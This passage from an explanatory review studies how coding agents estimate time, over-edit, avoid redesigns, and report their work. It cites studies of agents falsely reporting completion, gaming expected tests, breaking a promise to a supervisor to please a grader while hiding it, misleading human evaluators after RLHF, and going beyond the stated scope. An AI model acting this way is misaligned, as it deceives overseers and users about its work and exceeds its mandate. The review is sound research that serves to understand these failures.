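Two small open-weight models in Garikaparthi's study instead underestimated their times, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration. In an early experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Opus 4.8 came close, forecasting an average of 99 minutes for rebuilding a program and taking 85. This was partly luck, because Opus and GPT-5.5 each gave similar forecasts for most tasks, however long the tasks took. GPT-5.5 forecast an average of 72 minutes and took 17.5.

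The agent more likely says "weeks" because it is quoting the time a human would need. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a skilled professional would take, Claude Fable 5's estimates were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. The gap was far larger for some large jobs. Fable estimated that reimplementing LuaJIT, a fast version of the Lua programming language, would take itself 480 minutes and a person 240,000 minutes, or about two working years.

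A developer who hears "three weeks" should therefore ask whether that means a person's time or the agent's. None of these studies covers reworks that take an agent several days, so they can't show how large the error would be on one. Even a correct estimate of the agent's time may leave out the human work, such as reviewing forty files, arranging the move of live orders and confirming with the accountants that the export still works.

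### The risk of breaking things

The second premise has much better support. In CodeTaste, the models failed the test check on 24% to 70% of tasks even with detailed instructions. Sonnet 4.5 often used search-and-replace commands across the whole repository, which sometimes left the code inconsistent. GPT-5.2 made more targeted edits and broke less, but it cost more to run.

A larger change doesn't always break more. GPT-5.2 passed the test check on 87 tasks both when it worked from a focus area alone and when it planned first and wrote much larger patches. The other four models scored 8 to 23 points lower when they planned first. All five models are older than the best current ones, so failure rates may now be lower, but they probably still depend on how the agent carries out the work.

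The tests can also miss damage. In *REFINE*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had three newer models refactor 450 Java files, one at a time. An automatic checker then detected 68% to 73% fewer code smells. But some rewritten files were missing public methods, which other parts of a program may call, or had altered assertions, which stop the program when something is wrong. The researchers compared the files without running them in their projects, so they treat the rewrites as candidates that still need compiling, testing and human review.

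A high risk is a reason to add tests, divide the work or keep the old version available for a while, but it doesn't by itself show that the rework is a mistake. In the storage job, the main danger was the accountants' export, which no test covered. The agent called the rework "very risky", which gave the developer only a reason to stop. If it had named the untested export, the developer would have had something specific to act on.

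### Whether the present design is adequate

Agents' own judgments are weak evidence for the third premise. Agents tend to overrate their work, and the CodeTaste cases suggest that they often overlook structural changes unless somebody points them out. Thillen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which language models identified fewer than a fifth of the refactoring opportunities that human developers had proposed.

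The problems with keeping a poor design often appear only when the program has to grow. Thillen and colleagues give the example of a web browser that autonomous agents built in early 2026. The agents made quick progress at first but stalled because they could no longer extend their own code.

Evidence on how agents affect software architecture is mixed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites research showing that the structure of agents' code deteriorates faster than that of human code over long series of changes. It also cites Larsen and Moghaddam, who studied Java projects and found no change in the number of architectural smells after the projects adopted agents. Their result is evidence against the idea that agents inevitably ruin a program's architecture, though it doesn't show that the designs were good.

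Whether a design is adequate also depends on plans that the agent may not know about. Forty files that each read and write orders directly are a serious problem if the shop will open five branches next year, but they hardly matter if it will close in March. The agent can't learn the shop's plans by counting files, so it has to ask about them.

The conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true, because the patch and the full rework are not the only choices. The agent could add the lock today, then move all forty callers behind one storage module, and later replace the files with a database. Each step would leave the program working, and the developer could stop after any of them.

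### When the advice is sound

Joel Spolsky's essay *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000) is the classic warning against rewrites. Spolsky, a software developer and writer, criticised Netscape for rewriting its web browser from scratch. The rewrite had left the company without a major new release for almost three years while its competitors moved ahead.

His main argument is that old code contains fixes for problems that somebody had to discover in real use. Programmers find it harder to read code than to write it, so they tend to think an old program is messier than it is. A function that should be simple may have grown to two pages because it also handles a computer with little memory, or a user who pulls out a disk halfway through. A team that throws the code away loses those fixes, and has no particular reason to expect to do better the second time.

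An agent can produce a new version of a program in hours, but if it deletes an odd-looking line of the old code without understanding it, it loses any requirement recorded only in that line. Tests catch the loss only if somebody wrote one for that requirement. The rewrite of Bun had a very large test suite to catch such losses.

An agent has good reason to advise against replacing a fifteen-year-old billing program that has few tests and whose original developers have left. It is also right to object if the redesign wouldn't fix the reported problem or if the program will soon go out of use. A developer who overrules the agent in these cases because agents are thought to be too reluctant to make large changes could lose a good deal of working software.

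Spolsky thought developers could fix architectural problems by carefully moving code and changing the interfaces between its parts, without discarding the program. He described spending several months on that kind of work.

The storage job is much closer to the work Spolsky recommended than to Netscape's rewrite. The developer wants to replace one layer and keep the rest of the program. The code is also only a month old, so it has had little time to accumulate the fixes he wanted to protect.

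## Excessive editing when asked to refactor

In several studies from 2026, coding agents often failed to leave clean code alone, which suggests that they don't have a general aversion to changing code. However, one of these studies also found that agents add less unrequested refactoring to bug fixes than human developers do.

### Ten requests to refactor clean code

Jiang and colleagues gave five models 60 small Java codebases that needed little or no work. Fifty were published solutions to standard problems such as sorting and searching, each a single file of 13 to 229 lines. The other ten were highly graded student programs of about 1,400 to 2,100 lines.

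Another model played the developer. Over ten turns in the same session, it asked the agent to refactor the code, then to refactor it further. It was instructed not to say what to change or why, so the agent chose every edit itself.

The researchers measured churn, which is the number of lines the agent added, deleted or modified, divided by the length of the original code. Three of their measures matter most here:

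- **Churn before the first stop** adds up the edits until the first turn in which the agent changes nothing.
- **Churn after the first stop** adds up the edits in all later turns.
- **Edits despite a stop claim** is the share of turns with a "no change needed" message in which the agent changes the code anyway.

Suppose an agent works on a 100-line file for four turns and changes 80, 40, 0 and 30 lines. Its churn before the first stop is (80 + 40) / 100 = 1.2, and its churn after the stop is 30 / 100 = 0.3. If it said in both the third and fourth turns that the code needed no more work, the third measure is 50%, because it edited the file in one of those two turns.

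In the experiment, agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns (15%). The results for the 50 single-file problems were:

| Model | Churn before the first stop | Edits despite a stop claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.22 | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.41 | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.52 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.52 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.97 | 16.0% |

Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on these files, in the third turn on average, but it also had the most churn after stopping (6.69), partly because it had about seven turns left to start again. GPT-5.4 had no churn after stopping only because it never stopped. Over all ten turns, Opus changed about 16 times as many lines as the original file contained, compared with about 10 times for Sonnet and GPT-5.5 and 31 times for GPT-5.4.

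These multiples are so large partly because the files are small. Adding 40 lines to a 13-line file gives a churn of 3.1. On the student programs, average churn before the first stop was between 0.47 and 0.88, but those programs are long enough that this still means roughly 650 to 1,800 changed lines.

Opus also edited the student programs in 71.7% of the turns in which it seemed to say that no change was needed. The measure can't establish that Opus was contradicting itself, because the researchers found these claims with a keyword search, which might also match an agent that makes one last edit and reports that the rest of the code is fine. Their accuracy figures imply that the search flagged about 600 turns, of which about 170 contained edits. Those 170 turns count as false alarms in the search's precision (72%) and as contradictions in this measure, so some of them are probably harmless.

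### What the extra edits achieved

Code smells and other signs of poor quality fell sharply after the first round of refactoring and then levelled off, while the classes became more dependent on one another as editing continued. The first round was probably worth doing, so the later rounds are better evidence of over-compliance.

Those rounds mostly made the programs bigger. In the student programs, GPT-5.5 split off a new function or class an average of 22.6 times per codebase, but folded one back into its caller only 0.1 times. Agents also undid some of their own work. In the single-file problems, GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 classes and methods that it had added.

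More reasoning didn't help in a smaller test with GPT-5.5, and requests written in the style of an experienced developer increased the churn. Jiang and colleagues also saw agents keep editing in large open-source projects, including Elasticsearch and Spring Boot, so the behaviour isn't confined to tiny programs. Single turns changed thousands of lines, although these were a smaller share of the code. Those edits are harder to call unnecessary, because large projects usually do have something left to improve.

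The simulated developer is a worst case by design, since few people ask for more refactoring ten times without giving a goal. Repeated requests also imply that the last result wasn't good enough, so an agent that tries again is arguably following instructions. It would be better to ask what the developer wants, which agents did in 275 of the 454 turns without edits. The researchers ran each model only once per codebase and didn't check whether the programs still worked afterwards.

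### Bug reports that need no fix

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents make unnecessary edits even without an insistent user. It uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real GitHub issues. The researchers applied the developers' fix to each project and then gave agents the original bug report. The same situation arises in real projects when somebody fixes a bug and nobody closes the report.

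The agents should have left the program alone, though they could edit tests, comments and documentation without penalty. They changed the program in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows how often each one made unwanted edits.

| Instruction added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
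| None | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the task | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Sonnet recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs with the last two instructions. But it made far fewer edits with the last one, so permission to do nothing mattered more than a better diagnosis.

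When Sonnet made unwanted edits without an added instruction, it usually hadn't noticed the fix. It said the bug was gone in only 25.7% of those runs. It had looked at the project's history, where the fix was the latest entry, in 63.8% of the runs where it left the code alone, against 31.4% of the runs with unwanted edits. Much of the over-editing therefore seems to come from not checking whether the bug had already been fixed.

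The same models also made the opposite mistake of leaving code alone when it needed changing. In 150 further tasks, the project contained a weaker model's failed attempt at a fix. Sonnet made no changes in 71% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. Telling them that they could leave the code unchanged raised these figures to 81% and 94%. The agents seem to have trouble telling whether code needs work, and the wording of the request then influences whether they edit it. A general bias for or against editing wouldn't explain both mistakes.

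### Unrequested refactoring in bug fixes

Agents sometimes restructure code that nobody asked them to touch. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to remove three lines of unused code and made 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files.

That case is far from typical. Tian and colleagues examined 3,691 agent-written patches for 128 Java issues, none of which was mainly about refactoring. They found refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches and in 36.72% of human developers' patches for the same issues. The agents averaged 0.66 refactorings per patch, and the developers averaged 1.75. The agents most often gave a name to part of a long expression, while the developers most often moved a block of code into its own function.

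An agent that refactors less doesn't necessarily refactor better. One model acting as a judge found an unnecessary or unsafe change in 50% of the agent patches that contained refactoring, and another found one in 71%. That is about 11% and 15% of all agent patches. No human checked these verdicts on a large scale. Patches with refactoring also had 58% lower odds of compiling, after controlling for task, model and patch size. The refactoring may not be the cause, since an agent that has misunderstood a program may both restructure it and get the fix wrong. The models are also old, from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

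Newer models write longer patches than developers do, but much of the extra length is not program code. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied 7,660 successful patches from 18 models. They removed each block of a patch in turn, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. Of the edits that the tests didn't require, 61% were to test files and 13% were to documentation. Many reviewers would welcome those edits. About 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developers'. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, the figures were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

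The agents' small advantage on SWE-bench Verified depends on how unnecessary code is measured. When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if it matched the behaviour of the developer's patch, the agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers. That check probably favours the developers, because it uses their patches as the reference. When current agents fix a bug successfully, they seem to add about as little unnecessary code as developers do. The study leaves out failed patches, which may contain more unnecessary code.

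### Following the request as worded

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that agents are reluctant to redesign, such as the async refactoring that an agent left unused and the partial reworks in CodeTaste. Agents may behave in both ways because they take the latest request literally. "Refactor further" would then produce more refactoring, a bug report would produce a patch, and a clear order to replace a design would produce a replacement.

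The first two predictions have good support. The FixedBench instructions changed how often agents edited working code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) found a similar effect on 400 short functions with one or two small planted bugs. In one function, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines to fix an error that needed a one-line change. Telling the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced excess editing by about a third on average across the models, and slightly more of the fixes worked.

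*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) summarises results from Qu and colleagues, who compared prompts with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none of the runs with it.

Agents also follow bad advice. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task, such as a mistaken guess about the cause of a bug. This lowered five models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9% to 21%, even though the suggestion was not an order and the rest of the task was unchanged.

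The third prediction fails in the async case, because Greenblatt had asked for a change to the whole repository. Agents also ignore explicit limits. Of the problems that developers raised in the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, 38.33% involved a broken constraint and 10.20% involved actions beyond the stated scope. In one case, a developer wanted a minimal change to let a database column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. These percentages cover only sessions that went wrong, so they don't show how often agents stay within limits.

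Compliance also varies between agents. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test in which a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, while Claude Code never did. Six replies are too few to rank the agents reliably, but a single rule about following requests is unlikely to describe every agent.

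### Favouring cheap, visible edits

Another possibility is that agents favour edits that take little effort and look productive. They would then add more than they remove, make many small changes, and leave the tedious part of a large job unfinished. In the storage job, for example, an agent might edit a clean file ten times without moving the last six callers.

The growth that Jiang and colleagues observed fits this explanation, as does the unused code in the async case. The extra tests in Goel and colleagues' data fit less well because, although they may look productive, they also caught 68% of the small bugs the researchers planted to test them.

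Agents' refactoring in real projects is also less superficial than this explanation suggests. In *Agentic Refactoring*, the most common single operations were renaming a variable and changing its type, but high-level changes made up 52.4% of the total. The refactoring made the code slightly smaller and less complex, but didn't consistently reduce the number of code smells.

The explanation is hard to test with existing data because none of these studies measured how much effort an edit took or how productive it looked to the user. Without those measurements, almost any edit can be described as low-effort after the fact.

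### Editing without replacing the design

Agents may also edit freely within a design but seldom replace it. If so, they would change a lot of code but keep the same structure, unless someone else supplied a new one.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Agents built programs in stages, extending their own code each time to meet new requirements. For example, a code-search tool at first had to search only Python files, and later files in several other languages. An agent that had written Python-specific logic throughout the program would eventually need to restructure it.

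The agents tended to add new logic to existing functions. In one program, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The share of a program's complexity in its most complex functions rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human projects the researchers examined. Instructions to write cleaner code or plan first improved the agents' initial code but generally didn't slow its decline in quality.

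Nobody asked these agents for a redesign, though. Their standard instructions were only to solve the problem and keep track of the software it depended on, so they may have been following the request as worded. The cause of the pattern is also unclear. An agent might keep a design because it can't devise a better one, because it doesn't notice the problem, or because training has discouraged large changes.

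### What would separate the explanations

No published study seems to have tested these three explanations together. All three predict many edits when a developer keeps asking for more refactoring, so repeating the experiment by Jiang and colleagues wouldn't tell them apart. An experiment based on the storage job could, by changing one thing at a time. The table shows how each change should affect the share of the rework the agent completes.

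| Change to the job | If agents follow the wording | If agents favour cheap, visible edits | If agents seldom replace a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer says explicitly that all file storage must go | Large increase | Little change | Little change |
| The developer supplies a tool that updates all forty callers | Little change | Large increase | Little change |
| The developer supplies a finished design for the database layer | Little change | Little change | Large increase |

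Each explanation could be partly right, in which case all three changes would help somewhat. The experiment would need code that requires a new design, and it would have to record how much the agent edited and whether the old design was gone at the end.

In CodeTaste, GPT-5.2 did far better with a detailed description of the refactoring than with only a focus area. This comes close to testing the explanation in the third row, but the detailed description both clarified the request and supplied the design, so the improvement fits both the first and third explanations.

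## How training and instructions may produce the pattern

An agent that edits freely, leaves the old design in place and reports the job as done may have learned all of these habits in training. The usual argument for this has four steps:

1. Graders often see an agent's report better than they see its work.
2. A report that sounds complete therefore tends to score higher than one that admits a gap.
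3. Training strengthens whatever scores well.
4. The habit carries over into ordinary use.

Suppose the storage job were a training exercise and the agent had moved thirty-four of the forty callers. In this made-up example, the grader gives 1 to any report it accepts as complete, 0.6 for reporting that six callers remain, and 0 to a false claim that it catches. If it catches one false claim in five, falsely claiming to have finished scores 0.8 on average, more than the 0.6 for admitting the gap.

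Moving the last six files would still score 1, though, so a careless grader alone doesn't make the false claim the best-scoring choice. The agent also needs a reason not to finish, such as a deduction for long runs. If each extra file lowers the score by 0.05, finishing scores 0.7 and the false claim scores higher. The false claim also scores higher if the last six files are too hard for the agent.

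### What the grader can check

The first step is true of only some kinds of training. A simple test-based grader doesn't take the agent's work report as input, so a false report has no effect on the score. Human and model graders usually read the report, and they rely on it most when the work is hard to check in any other way.

In the Redwood Research post that proposed apparent-success-seeking, Greenblatt attributes the pattern mainly to hard-to-check tasks. He guesses that training rewarded agents for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. He infers this from how the agents behave, so his account needs support from studies of training itself.

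### Whether graders prefer agreeable answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in the data used to train preference models, which score answers in RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and worked out which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful answers.

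The researchers then tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. In each of 266 prompts, a user stated a mistaken belief, and the model scored answers that agreed with or corrected the user. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

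The 95% figure comes from a comparison that favored agreeing answers. The researchers picked each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, which made it unusually persuasive, and compared it with a correction that gave no reasons. Training with this preference model had mixed effects. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier stages probably contributed.

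Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, object that agreeing with the user is often correct. In three collections of human choices, they found that people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These margins were often largest where the user was right.

When the user was wrong, the results differed between collections. On false claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters from five countries to study their different values. Whether people reward flattery seems to depend on who they are and what they are asked to judge.

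Model graders can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with a model grader whose criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a copy trained with criteria that played those values down. This is a small effect, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. When they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

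Both studies measure agreement with what the user says, not how agents report their own work. A grader that favours "you're right" might also favour a report that says "all forty files moved", but neither study tested that.

### Training on what looks right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies a case closer to that of an agent presenting its own work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models with imperfect graders, then asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after the training.

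For the programming experiment, the researchers first watched how people check a program and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. To imitate this, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass only the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. In the other experiment, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right.

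| Experiment | Wrong answers that people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions, with a grader built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a grader built from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points overall, although hardly any more of them were correct. The students spent slightly longer on each of the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't getting careless. The trained model's wrong programs tended to pass the students' own tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One of them passed every test that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full tests, but its code was clearer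 and its mistake was easy to find.

The arguments about the passages are more like work reports, because in both the model defends a claim to somebody with little time to check it. After training, the model contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer and made up more convincing evidence. In one case it invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with an accurate grader. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence for the second and third steps of the argument, because the training method was the same and the main difference was the grader's accuracy.

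However, the models were small even by 2024 standards, and they answered single questions without using tools. The programming grader ran tests and didn't read explanations, so the programming experiment shows that training on weak tests can make a model's work more misleading even when nobody rewards persuasive writing.

### OpenAI's explanation of o3

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, published in August 2025, says that reasoning models may learn during training to lie about completing a task, or to sound too sure of an answer, because doing so earns reward. In one test, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

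OpenAI can examine its own training runs, so its explanation deserves some weight, but the company was also promoting GPT-5 as an improvement on o3. On this test, o3 had the problem and GPT-5 had much less of it. The two models differ in many ways, so the percentages don't show which part of o3's training was responsible.

### What a model believes its grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied o3's training more directly. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that aimed only at improving its abilities and included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the model did what it believed its grader rewarded, even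 if its developer wanted something else. The honesty experiment had four steps:

1. They used a model to write thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the two preferences are swapped.
2. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on each set, so that the two copies held opposite beliefs.
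3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needs that tool to finish.
4. They compared how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
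| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In one run, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership condemned any broken promise, and then that the grader would run tests, which would fail if the model kept its promise. The model broke the promise and didn't tell the user.

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the fictional documents. Telling it that the grader rewards completion therefore changed its behavior very little, while telling it that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior a great deal. This would be expected if the model had already learned that graders reward completion.

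Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The grader's supposed preference influenced later checkpoints more than earlier ones, while the relative influence of users, leadership and the law changed much less. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less certain on the agentic coding exercises, which most resemble coding agents' everyday work.

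The researchers also looked at a model that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where it could score by tampering with the tests. The grader influenced one of this model's style choices by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The fictional documents never mentioned tampering, so learning one way to cheat seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general. This supports the fourth step, that habits from training carry over into other situations. In a second model trained the same way, the increase was much smaller, from 2 to 15 points.

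The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so they differed from the o3 that customers used. The results are still the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make a commercial model more willing to be dishonest to score well.

### When doing and reporting always coincide

The argument about graders holds only if some false reports scored well in training. Even if none scored well, agents could have learned to make false reports through goal misgeneralisation, in which a model behaves correctly throughout training but learns a different goal from the one its developers intended. The difference shows only in new situations. In one example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead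 of looking for the coin.

If every coding exercise in training were short enough for the agent to finish, and every attempt that ended in "Done" were complete, the agent might learn to do the whole job and then report what happened. Or it might learn to write "Done" after a reasonable amount of work and a passing test. Even a perfect grader would give both habits full marks. Their reports would differ only on a job the agent was likely to leave unfinished, such as changing a function with forty callers when no test covers the last six.

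*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* gives a similar explanation for the agent that worked in a company's business software and reported success whatever it had done. Code gives constant, clear feedback because it either runs or produces an error, and the paper suggests that training on it therefore teaches agents to treat a program that runs as a task that has succeeded. In one task, the agent had to order only from American suppliers. Its code ran but didn't follow this policy, because it ignored the suppliers' addresses and picked companies with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names.

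The two explanations call for different fixes. If graders rewarded false reports, developers could keep the same exercises and use a better grader. If agents in training had always done what they reported, a better grader would change nothing, and developers would need to add exercises that agents often fail to finish. In Wen and colleagues' study, a better grader helped a lot on the same kinds of problem, which favours the first explanation for those models. The late o3 checkpoint also fits the first explanation better, because its behaviour depended heavily on what the model believed about its grader, and a fixed habit of finishing at any cost wouldn't.

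Neither result establishes which cause explains the behavior of current coding agents, and both could contribute. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a case where the two overlap. If most users in a set of preference data are right, people will choose agreeable answers for good reasons, but the model may still learn to agree with everyone. An AI company could get better evidence by searching its training records for false reports that scored well. Finding very few would weaken the argument about graders.

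### Pressure to stop early

A false report of completion usually involves work that the agent stopped before finishing. Greenblatt suggests two aspects of training that may cause agents to stop early. One is a length penalty, a deduction for long runs like the one in the example with made-up numbers. The other is truncation, where the harness cuts off a run that exceeds the context window and the attempt fails. In either case, an agent would score better by stopping early than by completing the work properly.

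This is conjecture, based mainly on when his agents stopped. Claude Opus 4.5 would often finish just before its context window filled up. Opus 4.6 had a window of a million tokens, five times as large, but tended to leave work incomplete from around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. A last-minute rush doesn't easily explain that. The model might have learned the habit on shorter runs, or it might get worse at keeping track of a long job.

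Context anxiety, the tendency to wrap up early near a supposed context limit, is the best-documented form of the problem. Anthropic found it so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that compaction didn't solve it, so the harness had to keep starting new agents with an empty context window. With Opus 4.5, the engineer found the behaviour "largely removed" and let the agent work in one continuous session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the stronger claim that with Opus 4.5 "the behavior was gone".

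That seems to conflict with Greenblatt's experience of the same model. The difference may come from how they used it. The Anthropic engineer's harness had the agent build one feature at a time, with a second agent testing the result, while Greenblatt often set large and loosely specified tasks. An agent has less chance to rush a small job, and a tester is more likely to notice if it does. Neither published counts.

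The behaviour changed from one model to the next, so it isn't an unavoidable feature of language models. The cause of the change is unclear, because Opus 4.5 was also a more capable model. Context anxiety can't be the main reason that agents leave work unfinished, since newer models left files unread in OverclaimBench even when everything would have fitted in the context window.

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu proposes that agents stop when they think they have satisfied the grader. While training and evaluating large coding agents, Fu saw them reason about which tests the evaluation would probably run. The agents then wrote a couple of easy tests and ended the run as soon as those passed. They did just enough to pass the check they expected, and missed unusual cases and sometimes the main requirement. They didn't cheat by changing the grader's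 tests or faking results.

Fu illustrates this with an example from Google DeepMind. An agent has to write a test and then a function that passes it. It learns to test only that an empty list produces an empty list, and then writes a function that always returns an empty list. An agent on the storage job could do something similar by saving one order to the database, reading it back and declaring the migration complete.

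Easy tests alone could reflect laziness or poor skill, so it helps that Fu saw the agents mention the evaluation in their reasoning. But Fu gives no counts, and one of the findings cited in support is contrary evidence. In a training run at OpenAI, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, which are more like ordinary coding exercises, the share stayed at zero, though the model may have suspected a test without saying so.

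Greenblatt's agents were also reluctant to test a whole program from start to finish, and preferred narrow tests they could be confident of passing. He suspects that failing tests were correlated with low scores in training, and that the agents therefore learned to avoid seeing failures.

### Why agents might avoid a redesign

No study seems to have traced reluctance to redesign back to training, so its possible causes are more speculative still.

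One possible reason agents avoid redesign is that test-based graders penalize breakage and give no credit for better structure. Suppose each edited file has an independent 1% chance of breaking a test, and an attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A one-file patch then scores 0.99 on average, while a forty-file rework scores 0.67. An agent trained on many such exercises would learn to edit as few files as possible.

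Agents can rerun the tests and fix what they broke before they finish, so the penalty for a large change may be mostly extra time. That matters only if training discourages long runs. The incentive to avoid a redesign also disappears if the exercise includes tests that only the new design can pass.

Greenblatt suspects that penalties in training played a part in the async refactoring case, and also suggests that the agent had a less innocent reason for leaving the old tests alone, since moving them to the new functions would have made it more obvious if those functions didn't work.

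The exercises may also be too small. If they resemble the public benchmarks, where a typical solution changes only a few lines, an agent gets much more practice at fixing a program within its existing design than at replacing the design. This could be another case of goal misgeneralisation, because when every exercise calls for a small fix, an agent that learns to leave the structure alone makes the same edits as one that learns to do what the task requires.

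GPT-5.2 made large refactorings on CodeTaste when given detailed instructions, which suggests that any habit of making small changes is easy to override. It changed much less when it had to choose the refactoring itself. Training on small exercises could explain this, but so could uncertainty about what the developer wanted.

A third possible source is the human writing used in pretraining. Programmers have warned each other about rewrites since at least Spolsky's 2000 essay, and they reasonably estimate that a rewrite done by people will take weeks or months. A model trained on much of this advice may repeat it even when an agent could do the job in an afternoon. If this is the main cause, the same reluctance should appear before reinforcement learning. A fairly simple test would be to compare a model's advice about rewrites before and after that stage.

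Whatever the cause, OpenAI treats willingness to take on large tasks as something that can improve. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* advertises the model as more proactive than its predecessors at ambitious tasks, without "balking at high complexity". The phrase suggests that OpenAI had noticed this reluctance in its earlier models, but it is promotional and gives no measurements.

### Instructions outside training

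An agent may also avoid a redesign because it is following an instruction to keep its changes small. The instruction might come from the harness or from a project file such as CLAUDE.md. A developer who asks for a new storage layer may not have read the harness's standing instructions and may have forgotten what is in the project file.

Agents often edit more than the task needs, so vendors and development teams have reason to ask for small changes. Zhu and colleagues found that such instructions reduce excess editing in fixes to short functions, where a small change was the right answer. If the same instruction stayed in place during a rework, it would conflict with the developer's request, and the agent would have to choose which to follow.

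Anthropic's engineer saw instructions widen the scope of the work instead. So that users wouldn't have to write a detailed specification, the engineer added a planning agent that wrote one from a short description of the application. The engineer told the planner to be ambitious about scope, and it turned a one-sentence request for a tool for making retro video games into a plan with 16 features. Without the planner, the coding agent had no specification to work from and built an application with fewer features. Both setups used the same model, so training can't account for the difference.

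Instructions can also give an agent an excuse to stop. Greenblatt found that his agents cited time constraints if his prompt implied any need for speed, and cited their budget if he gave them one. He removed anything that suggested hurry and considered setting budgets higher than he wanted. Training may have taught the agents to finish early, and a harmless remark about time may then trigger that habit.

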